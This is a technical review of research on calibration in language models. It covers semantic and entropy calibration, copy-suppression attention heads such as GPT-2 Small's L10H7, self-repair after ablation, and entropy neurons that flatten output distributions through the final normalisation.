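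This test used ten bins, which is coarse. At any position, at most nine tokens can have a probability above 0.1, so nearly the whole vocabulary falls in the lowest bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. In two other models, however, the measure was fairly stable as the number of bins increased from 5 to 500. Its relative standard deviation was about 8%, compared with more than 40% for the measure that treats each token separately.

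### From tokens to answers

Users usually care about the meaning of a reply. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so it splits the probability of one answer among several strings.

Nakkiran and colleagues group such strings with a function B that assigns each reply to a class. A class's probability is the total probability of its strings. A model is B-confidence-calibrated if its most probable class is right as often as that probability implies. They call this semantic calibration when B groups replies by meaning. Pretraining scores only tokens, so it isn't obvious why semantic calibration should appear.

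Their explanation starts by extending the local-optimality result. They prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the following kind lowers its log loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by e^τ, where τ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends only on the top class's probability, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

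Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on each of a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of that answer's strings by 0.64 (τ = −0.44) brings the 70% down to 60% after rescaling. This lowers the log loss by an average of 0.023 nats per question.

A language model has to make this change one token at a time. Before rescaling, it must multiply the probability of each candidate token by

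1 + (e^τ − 1) g

where g is the probability that the reply will end in the top class if the model chooses that token. In the example, with "Paris" as the top answer, the first token could change as follows.

| First token | g | Multiplier | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.64 | falls by a seventh |
| "It" (as in "It's …") | 0.7 | 0.75 | none |
| "Rome" | 0 | 1 | rises by a third |

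The model therefore needs to estimate what it will answer before it starts writing, although it doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit on top of the model could make the adjustment if the model had these estimates. They then assume that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. On that assumption, a base model should be semantically calibrated whenever it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers. They fully prove only the equivalence between calibration and local optimality, and the steps linking it to training remain partly conjectural.

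They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. For each question, they drew 50 replies from the model, grouped them by meaning and used the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Base models that answered in a word, a phrase or a full sentence were well calibrated in nearly every case, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, found that calibration improved with size.

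Base models that reasoned step by step before answering were poorly calibrated on mathematics. The theory allows for this, since a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Surprisingly, these models were underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin among the 50 replies. Post-training also often made models poorly calibrated.

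The researchers also tested more directly whether models could predict their own answers. They added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to immediately output the distribution of answers the original model would produce on GSM8K. Across 15 combinations of model size and reply style, the models were well calibrated where these predictions were accurate. Both prediction and calibration were poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is a correlation within one model family and one dataset, but it supports the proposed mechanism, not just the general claim that log loss helps.

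The theory also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

A model's next-token probabilities can also be well calibrated but say little about whether its answer is right. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that single-token probabilities in mathematical reasoning can be close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated as estimates of correctness. Patterns across the whole chain of reasoning were more reliable. A next-token probability depends on everything written so far, including mistakes, so after a wrong calculation a model may be justifiably certain which number comes next even though that number is the wrong answer.

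### Errors that build up over long texts

Calibration can also fail when a model continues its own writing for hundreds of tokens. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of −ln p over text it generates itself. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

Researchers tested base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 examples per dataset for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text grew longer, log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own continuations rose, so the gap between them widened. The models were therefore underconfident on their own text, and this excess entropy tends to make text incoherent.

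During pretraining, a model predicts each token from human-written text, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier output. One odd token can therefore put it in an unfamiliar context and make further odd tokens more likely. If a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). The square-root term is ten times larger at step 1,000 than at step 10. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) also concludes, from an earlier form of this bound, that even a small cross-entropy gives little control over long generations in the worst case.

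Calibration error on prose falls only slowly as models get larger. Cao and colleagues fitted calibration error as a power of model size and found exponents of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. They estimate that with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data.

They explain the difference with a simple model in which a text derails whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of derailing after training on m tokens scales as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the chance barely falls as m grows. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The match is only suggestive because there are just three datasets.

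This failure is also a failure of local optimality. Suppose we raise the probability of each whole text to a power b and rescale so that all texts sum to one. At b = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to b is

log loss − entropy

The entropy is too high, so the slope is negative and a slightly larger b would lower the log loss. Pretraining doesn't achieve this reduction, probably because the adjustment is hard to learn. To make it token by token, a model would have to predict how much entropy would follow each possible next token.

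Lowering the temperature at each step is much easier, but it doesn't account for this future entropy. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. They prove that a procedure using predictions of future entropy could calibrate a model without raising log loss, if other models could learn to predict that entropy accurately. The procedure is too slow for practical use. Whether training on log loss produces calibration therefore seems to depend on how easily a network can learn the necessary adjustment.

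### Calibrated outputs and internal components

These results describe only the probabilities that a network produces. Błasiok and colleagues' argument relies only on the possibility of extra layers that could correct a network's output, so it doesn't show that the suppression components researchers find in late layers are such layers. Nakkiran and colleagues' proof similarly relies on a small circuit that a model could contain, and it doesn't show that any model does.

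A local minimum of the loss does not favour suppression over weaker promotion either. Suppose one network has an attention head that adds 2 to a token's logit and another that subtracts 0.5, while a second network has a single head that adds 1.5. Both networks could give identical, perfectly calibrated probabilities. If both are at a local minimum, a tiny change in the strength of any of the three heads leaves the loss almost unchanged. Calibration measurements can't distinguish these networks, so researchers have to examine the heads and neurons directly.

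## How do attention heads push down a token the model is about to predict?

In copy suppression, an attention head finds an earlier copy of a token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. Researchers have studied this most closely in L10H7, which is head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

### Heads that write against the right answer

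Heads that push down a likely token were puzzling at first because they seemed to make the model worse. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After John and Mary arrived at the shop, Mary handed some milk to". The right answer is "John", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). The paper describes a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the name movers, attends to "John" and raises its logit, while another, the negative name movers, also attends to "John" but lowers its logit. The model still answers correctly, but by a smaller margin.

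Researchers found a similar oddity while studying induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Marie" and raises the logit of "Curie". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads as ones that match an earlier prefix and copy what came after it. The paper also reports some heads, now known as anti-induction heads, that match the prefix but lower the logit of the token that followed.

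*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains why training to reduce the loss would leave such heads in place. It examines L10H7, one of the negative name movers, on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. In both of the tasks above, the right answer is a token that the model should copy from the text, but in ordinary writing, copying is often a mistake.

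Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Copy suppression takes three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", copying it from the text.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

As an example with invented numbers, if the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 0.5, "war" 0.3 and everything else 0.2, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33. The loss when "war" comes next falls from 1.20 to 0.71, even though the head leaves the logit of "war" unchanged. Without L10H7, GPT-2 Small actually completes the phrase with a second "love".

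To see how typical this is, McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of completions where ablating L10H7 raised the loss most. These account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample of these completions, the same earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head (as read by the logit lens), among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In a text about Adobe users and their "easy-to-guess Adobe" passwords, for example, the head lowered the logit for repeating "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

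### What the head attends to

An attention head's weights determine where it attends and what it writes, and researchers can study the two separately. Leaving out some constants, for a current position d and a position s at or before it,

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ W_QK x_s

output(d) = Σ_s a(d, s) W_OV x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the normalised residual streams at the two positions. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, a(d, s), which sum to one. The matrix W_QK therefore controls where the head attends (the QK circuit, for "query" and "key"), while W_OV controls what it writes (the OV circuit, for "output" and "value").

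If L10H7 performs copy suppression, a residual stream that predicts "love" should give its highest score to an earlier "love". McDougall and colleagues tested this using the model's weights, without running it on any text. They used a token's row of the unembedding matrix as x_d, which stands for a residual stream that predicts that token and nothing else. They used the first MLP block's output for a single token as x_s, because GPT-2's later layers rely on this more than on the original token vector. They computed the score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the highest score went to the same token.

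The head's attention depends on the token the model is predicting, rather than on the token at the current position. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to compute logits, so a head that merely matched similar vectors might also pass this test. But when the researchers used the first MLP block's output for both x_d and x_s, the match was much weaker. Name movers don't show this pattern. Their matching token had a median rank of 561 at best, whichever inputs the researchers tried.

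This test is idealised, because real residual streams contain far more than one predicted token. On real text, the researchers replaced the x_s of each heavily attended token with its component along the first MLP block's output. The median change in attention to these tokens was −0.09, which is large given that the average attention was 0.21.

### What the head writes

McDougall and colleagues tested the OV circuit in a similar way, by calculating how all the logits would change if the head attended only to a given token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000, and for 98.86% it was among the 5% that fell most. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their".

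The head behaves similarly on real text. When it gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

The token the head suppresses most is often a variant of the one it attends to. When it attends to "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" most, and when it attends to "Wrap", it may lower "wrapping" most. In 42% of the cases studied, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but did not rank first, and in 90% of these the top-ranked token was a variant of the same word. This is partly because related words have similar vectors, but that apparently doesn't explain all of it. Copy suppression thus seems to act on related forms of a word as well as the exact token.

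### How much of the head this explains

A head could pass these tests and still do mostly other things. To measure how much of L10H7's role is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head and checked how closely the model's output matched the original. They call this copy suppression-preserving ablation. It restricts the head in two ways:

- For each token the head attends to, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit.
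- It keeps the contributions of only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and replaces the rest with averages.

The score compares this with ablating the head's whole direct contribution to the logits:

share of effect preserved = 1 − D_restricted / D_ablated

Each D is the average KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after the change. If full ablation moved the output by 0.010 nats and restricting the head moved it by 0.002, the share preserved would be 80%. The table gives the real results, including a stricter test of the head's attention.

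| What the researchers kept | Share of effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only the lowering of attended tokens | 81.1% |
| Only attention to strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted tokens' directions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments for each token | 61% |

In the 1% of completions where the head matters most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1% of its effect. L10H7's overall score of 76.9% was the highest of any head in the last three layers, but each restriction alone preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. The restricted head recovered 82% of the effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute size of the change at each token.

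The last two rows of the table show that what the head writes is better understood than what triggers it. Recomputing the head's attention from only the predicted token's direction in the residual stream did not preserve most of its effect, so another part of the residual stream, at right angles to that direction, also guides the attention. McDougall and colleagues could not tell what this part represents, and they do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

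### The effect on loss and confidence

Ablating the direct path from L10H7 to the logits raised the average loss on OpenWebText by 0.0102 nats per token. Ablating only the indirect paths, through later heads and MLP blocks, raised it by 0.0016. The direct effect is only a third of one percent of the model's loss of about 3.03, but it comes from one of 144 heads.

The average also hides a lot of variation, since L10H7 harmed almost as many completions as it helped. This counts less against L10H7 than it might seem to, partly because the same pattern holds for almost all heads in the last three layers. Most of these have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, even if they help on average.

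Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a head can make most predictions slightly worse and still lower the average loss. Suppose a model gives a copied token a probability of 0.9, and a head lowers the token's logit by 1, reducing its probability to 0.77. The loss rises by 0.16 if the token comes next and falls by 0.84 if it doesn't. The head would therefore lower the average loss if the token came next less than 84% of the time.

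McDougall and colleagues also measured each head's effect on confidence by comparing the entropy of the model's output with and without the head's direct contribution. Most heads lower entropy, as expected if they help the model settle on a prediction. L10H7 raises it more noticeably than any other head, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also raise it.

Entropy alone doesn't show whether the extra caution is justified, so the researchers also built a measure of overconfidence. It uses the calibration curve, which plots how often predictions come true against the probabilities the model gave them. The measure compares this curve's departure from perfect calibration with that of a model that is always completely certain. A score of 1 means maximum overconfidence, and 0 means the model is calibrated. Most heads increase overconfidence, but the same three negative heads reduce it,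 with L10H7 reducing it the most.

According to one sentence in the paper's appendix, removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. But the paper's chart shows that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing its direct effect should make the model more overconfident. The sentence probably has the direction reversed.

These measurements support the paper's claim that L10H7 improves calibration in GPT-2 Small, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the 0.0102 nats comes from calibration. Some of it may come from better information instead, if L10H7 pushes down "love" more in contexts where repeating it would be wrong. McDougall and colleagues also point out that better calibration could be a side effect of the head rather than the reason training produced it.

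### Self-repair

Copy suppression depends on a prediction made earlier in the model, so it weakens when that prediction goes away. This helps explain some of the self-repair that occurs when researchers ablate a head. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the lead of "John" over "Mary", and the negative heads subtract 1. If researchers ablate the name movers, "John" is no longer a strong prediction, and the negative heads have little to suppress. The lead loses the 3 that the name movers added but regains the 1 that the negative heads subtracted, so it falls by only 2.

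McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how every later component's effect on the lead changed. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total self-repair. To confirm the cause, they replaced only the input that these heads receive from the name movers, using activations from prompts with other names. Normally the negative heads attend much more to "John" than to the first "Mary". With this change, the difference in attention fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

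Once the name movers are gone, the negative heads contribute to self-repair by suppressing "John" less. Backup heads also contribute. They attend to "John" more than they did while the name movers were copying it, and copy it themselves.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. L10H7 comes first, and once it has lowered a token, L11H10 tends to attend to that token less. The researchers tested this by hiding L10H7's output from L11H10 while leaving L10H7's own effect on the logits in place, so that both heads should suppress the same token at full strength. Hiding the output accounted for about half of the 0.0016 nats that L10H7's indirect paths contribute, which suggests that too much suppression raises the loss, as expected from the theory of proper scoring rules.

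The IOI task is narrow, so the 39% share found there is weak evidence about ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda looked for similar effects in a wider range of text and found them in individual neurons of the last MLP block. They ablated L10H11, a head in Pythia-160M, and identified the neuron that compensated most at each token. This neuron was usually lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation, and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

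The neurons involved vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so a few suppressing neurons can't account for everything the MLP block does.

Self-repair of this kind follows automatically whenever a later component subtracts from what an earlier one has added, so it doesn't require a part of the model that exists to repair damage. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts. But copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

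### When the text contradicts a fact

L10H7 and L11H10 also appear in research on how models handle conflicts between learned facts and statements in a prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". It favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

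The study measured how much each head raised the false answer's logit relative to the true one's. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 70% of the total push toward the true answer. Surprisingly, they did this by attending to the false answer, "Google", and lowering its logit, not by raising the logit of the true answer, "Apple". Ablating both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised that share from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

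These heads suppress copies whether or not the copied statement is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt instead of a false one, so that copying would give the right result. If the heads responded to falsehood, strengthening them should have made little difference, but the models got worse. With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. When Pythia-6.9B missed, it mostly wrote "the" or "also".

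The same study found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject itself included the right answer, as the name of a Microsoft product might include "Microsoft". With the heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the factual answer 71% of the time on these prompts. On the rest, it gave the factual answer only 23% of the time and gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Suppressing a wrong answer therefore doesn't ensure the right one, since the replacement depends on the model's other likely answers.

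In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that the model could no longer simply finish the sentence as before. With no change to its heads, GPT-2 Small then gave factual answers on 49.8% of prompts, compared with 5% in the original format. Strengthening the two heads reduced the false answers to 175 out of 4,329, but the model then gave neither the factual nor the false answer on more than 1,300 prompts.

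The effect of these heads also depends on the subject of the prompt. In Dotsinski and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 made the factual answer win in only three of the tested categories, which covered vehicles, computers and the internet. Campregher and colleagues found greater specialisation in Pythia-6.9B, where two heads favoured the false answer in some categories and the true answer in others. Their average effect across all categories appeared to be close to zero. A search that relies on averages could therefore miss suppression components that work only on certain topics.

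### Other heads and larger models

Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small. The first version of McDougall and colleagues' paper, *Copy Suppression* (2023), reports the attention test for every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most on this test were among the three that wrote most strongly against the right answer in the IOI task. The researchers also scored heads from several model families on IOI and on repeated random tokens, where induction heads do well. Among heads that wrote against the right answer in both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 scored highest on both. This is good evidence that negative name movers and anti-induction heads are often the same heads doing the same thing.

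In other models, suppression can support the right answer in the IOI task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each, they identified the head whose ablation most reduced the right name's lead over the repeated name. All three heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lower that name's logit.

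| Model | Head | Attention to the repeated name | Fall in the right name's lead when ablated | Accuracy when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | 1.59 | 99% |

Accuracy here means how often the model ranks the right name above the repeated one, so chance is 50%. The heads clearly contribute, but the larger models are still quite accurate without them. The heads might attend to any repeated name. These measurements don't establish that they respond to a predicted token, as L10H7 does.

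Some heads show a kind of suppression that has nothing to do with lowering a prediction. Head L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to others in the same category, so "dog" attends to "cat" and "horse", but it avoids other copies of "dog". The cause lies in its QK circuit. A token's score with itself depends only on the symmetric part of W_QK, and equals

Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)²

where x is the token's vector, the p_i are the eigenvectors of that symmetric part and the λ_i are their eigenvalues. For L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues that matter are negative, so a token can have a low score with itself but a high score with similar tokens. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues makes tokens attend to themselves more. This controls only where the head attends, so L1H5 is not a suppression component in the sense used here.

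The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in Pythia models with more than 6 billion parameters and in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. The strongest ones in Llama-2 had much smaller direct effects than L10H7. Some heads suppressed copies in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. In the IOI task, Llama-2's heads did not divide into positive and negative groups, so the model probably solves the task in another way. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across more of them, but they did not work out the mechanism in these models as they did for L10H7.

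Dotsinski and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had to choose between the false answer in the prompt and the true one, only one head stood out, and it promoted the false answer. Disabling that head, or multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Suppression in this model may be spread over many heads, or the researchers may have missed the important heads because they used the logit lens to find them.

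## How do single neurons lower confidence in all tokens at once?

The attention head L10H7 can lower the model's confidence in "love" in one sentence and "Adobe" in the next, because its output depends on the tokens it attends to. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it can only lower confidence in the same group of tokens every time, or in whichever token the model ranks highest.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds and found many neurons that each lower the logits of a fixed group of tokens. One suppresses tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and others suppress years such as "1970". In the second half of the network, neurons that raise a group of tokens become steadily more common, but at the very end suppressing neurons outnumber them. Suppressing neurons are active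 far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. The researchers think this happens when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that many raising and suppressing neurons together produce a better estimate than any one of them could.

Entropy neurons, which lower confidence in every token at once, took longer to explain.

### Large neurons that seemed to do nothing

While building a tool to trace information through GPT-2, Katz and Belinkov (2023, *VISIT*) found that each of layers 18 to 23 had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output vectors, but reading the vectors with the logit lens gave distributions closer to uniform than usual. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons acted as a regulariser or a constant bias, but did not test this by changing the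 neurons' activations.

Gurnee and colleagues came across the same kind of neuron while ranking neurons by the size of their weights. Training included weight decay, so a neuron that kept large weights should be doing something that lowers the loss. Most of the top neurons were active mainly on the token that marks the beginning of a text, but the 15th, neuron 945 of layer 23 (written 23.945), had the most even effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. That effect was tiny, and the neuron could not act through later layers either, because layer 23 is the last.

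The neuron could now affect the output only through the final normalisation. The researchers fixed its activation at higher and higher values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. The number the normalisation divides by and the entropy of the output both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. They also warned that forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text.

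### How a longer vector flattens the distribution

Suppose the residual stream is r and a neuron adds a vector n at right angles to r and to every row of the unembedding matrix. The numerator of each logit stays the same, because w_v · (r + n) = w_v · r. But S, the number by which the normalisation divides, is proportional to the length of the stream, which grows from |r| to √(|r|² + |n|²). Each logit therefore becomes

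new z_v = z_v / √(1 + (|n| / |r|)²)

This is temperature scaling with T equal to the square root. If n is √3 times as long as r, the square root is √(1 + 3) = 2, so the stream doubles in length and every logit halves. Vectors of different lengths have these effects on the toy logits of 4, 2 and 0.

| Length of n relative to r | Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
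| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 1.73 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Even a vector half as long as the stream raises the temperature by only 12%, which helps explain why such a neuron would need large weights.

Such a neuron can also make the model more confident if the stream already contains a vector pointing the opposite way, because the neuron's output then cancels part of that vector and shortens the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 22 whose output vector points roughly opposite to that of 23.945 (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising the layer 22 neuron's activation lowered the entropy. Raising the activation of 23.945 itself also lowered the entropy in some cases, possibly because of such cancellation.

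### Directions that the output matrix almost ignores

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix has 50,257 rows, so one would expect no direction in the residual stream to be at right angles to all of them, and every direction to affect some token's logit. Stolfo and colleagues looked for directions that are nearly at right angles to every row.

The paper uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding matrix into 768 directions at right angles to each other, each with a singular value σ. Moving a distance of 1 along a direction changes the logits by a vector of length σ, so a direction with a tiny singular value barely affects them. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits, and together they form what the paper calls an effective null space. The output vectors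 of the model's entropy neurons lie almost entirely within it.

Dropout may partly explain why training leaves such a space, even though the model could use those directions to distinguish between tokens. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. Their explanation is that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which makes the rows of the matrix depend on one another. They expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, but this comparison didn't examine the neurons.

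A model can also use this space to mark the first token of the text, which has little to do with confidence. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. It usually attends to the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP block marks the first token with a very large vector that lies almost entirely in these directions.

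Removing the directions from the residual stream after an early layer damaged the model's predictions. To find out why, Cancedda swapped the contents of these directions between texts, which changes every position except the first. This did not cause the same sharp damage, so the directions seem to matter mainly for the attention sink. A null space might therefore form for reasons unrelated to confidence, and entropy neurons could then use it.

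### Testing the route through the normalisation

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small by measuring the cosine between each last-layer neuron's output vector and every row of the unembedding matrix, then taking the variance of those cosines. A low variance means the neuron moves all the logits by similar amounts, which should have little direct effect on the probabilities. They picked six neurons that had both low variance and large weights.

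They then ablated each neuron with and without S frozen, on 25,600 tokens of web text. The frozen run gives the direct effect on the loss and the normal run the total effect, so

share passing through the normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

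Neurons of this kind also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B. The mechanism is the same in Llama-2, although it uses RMSNorm. About 80% of the neurons' effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% did in the Pythia and Gemma models. Most of the effect in those models must therefore arise in some other way. The researchers suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are responsible, but they did not investigate this in detail.

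Such neurons are easy to miss because a common shortcut in interpretability research treats S as fixed when estimating what each component contributes. In GPT-2 Small, this shortcut made estimates for attention heads off by an average of about half the size of the true effect (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*).

Large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that affected the logits evenly and whose outputs lay mostly in the null space had smaller weights than other neurons. The researchers therefore selected neurons by those two properties alone.

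Their main experiment, like the one with the iPhone prompts, used prompts that contradict a learned fact, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, the researchers ablated 12 entropy neurons, less than 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer. Where the model had originally given neither the copied answer (Italy) nor the recalled one (France), it switched to the copied answer on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Ablating entropy neurons caused this switch on 6.2% of prompts in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. Switches from the recalled answer to the copied one were much rarer, at 0.4% in Phi-1.5 compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

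These numbers are small, but a pure temperature change would have produced no switches, because the models always chose the top-ranked token. The switches must come from the part of the neurons' output that reaches individual logits.

### Hedging on repeated text

Induction heads make a model very confident when a text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues used this to observe entropy neurons without artificially raising their activations. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by a copy of itself. During the second copy, loss and entropy fell steeply, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

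The researchers then stopped each neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy. Capping one of them, 11.2378, reduced the entropy during the second copy by up to 70%, so without the cap this neuron was making the model much less confident than it would otherwise have been. Capping the other neurons had much less effect, and for two of them it slightly raised the entropy. On natural web text with a repeated phrase of six tokens, capping 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but it reduced the entropy by at most 20%.

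Another of the six, 11.2870, is active mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat, when copying is least certain. For example, if a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and now reads "Mr.", a different name could easily follow.

Neuron 11.2378 slightly raises the loss on tokens the model predicts correctly and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example from web text, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron is active there and reduces the spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2 7B shows the same pattern.

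As with L10H7, lowering confidence reduces the average loss if the model is wrong often enough. For example, halving the logits lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.91, if we treat all other tokens as one outcome. This reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than 3.7% of the time when it gives a token a probability of 0.99.

Induction heads seem to activate neuron 11.2378. When the researchers disabled the head L5H1 by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation during the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation was still about 8. The average output contains almost nothing about which token to copy, so the neuron probably responds to the fact that the text is repeating. Induction heads may affect the neuron through other components, because their direct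 contribution to most of these neurons' activations was weak or had the wrong sign.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) tested whether this connection holds when a model answers questions from a document. The study ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models on questions the models had answered correctly. This tended to lower the entropy neurons' activations, while ablating random heads made little difference. Yet the entropy of the answers rose, so induction heads must add more confidence than the entropy neurons remove. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer left it nearly unchanged.

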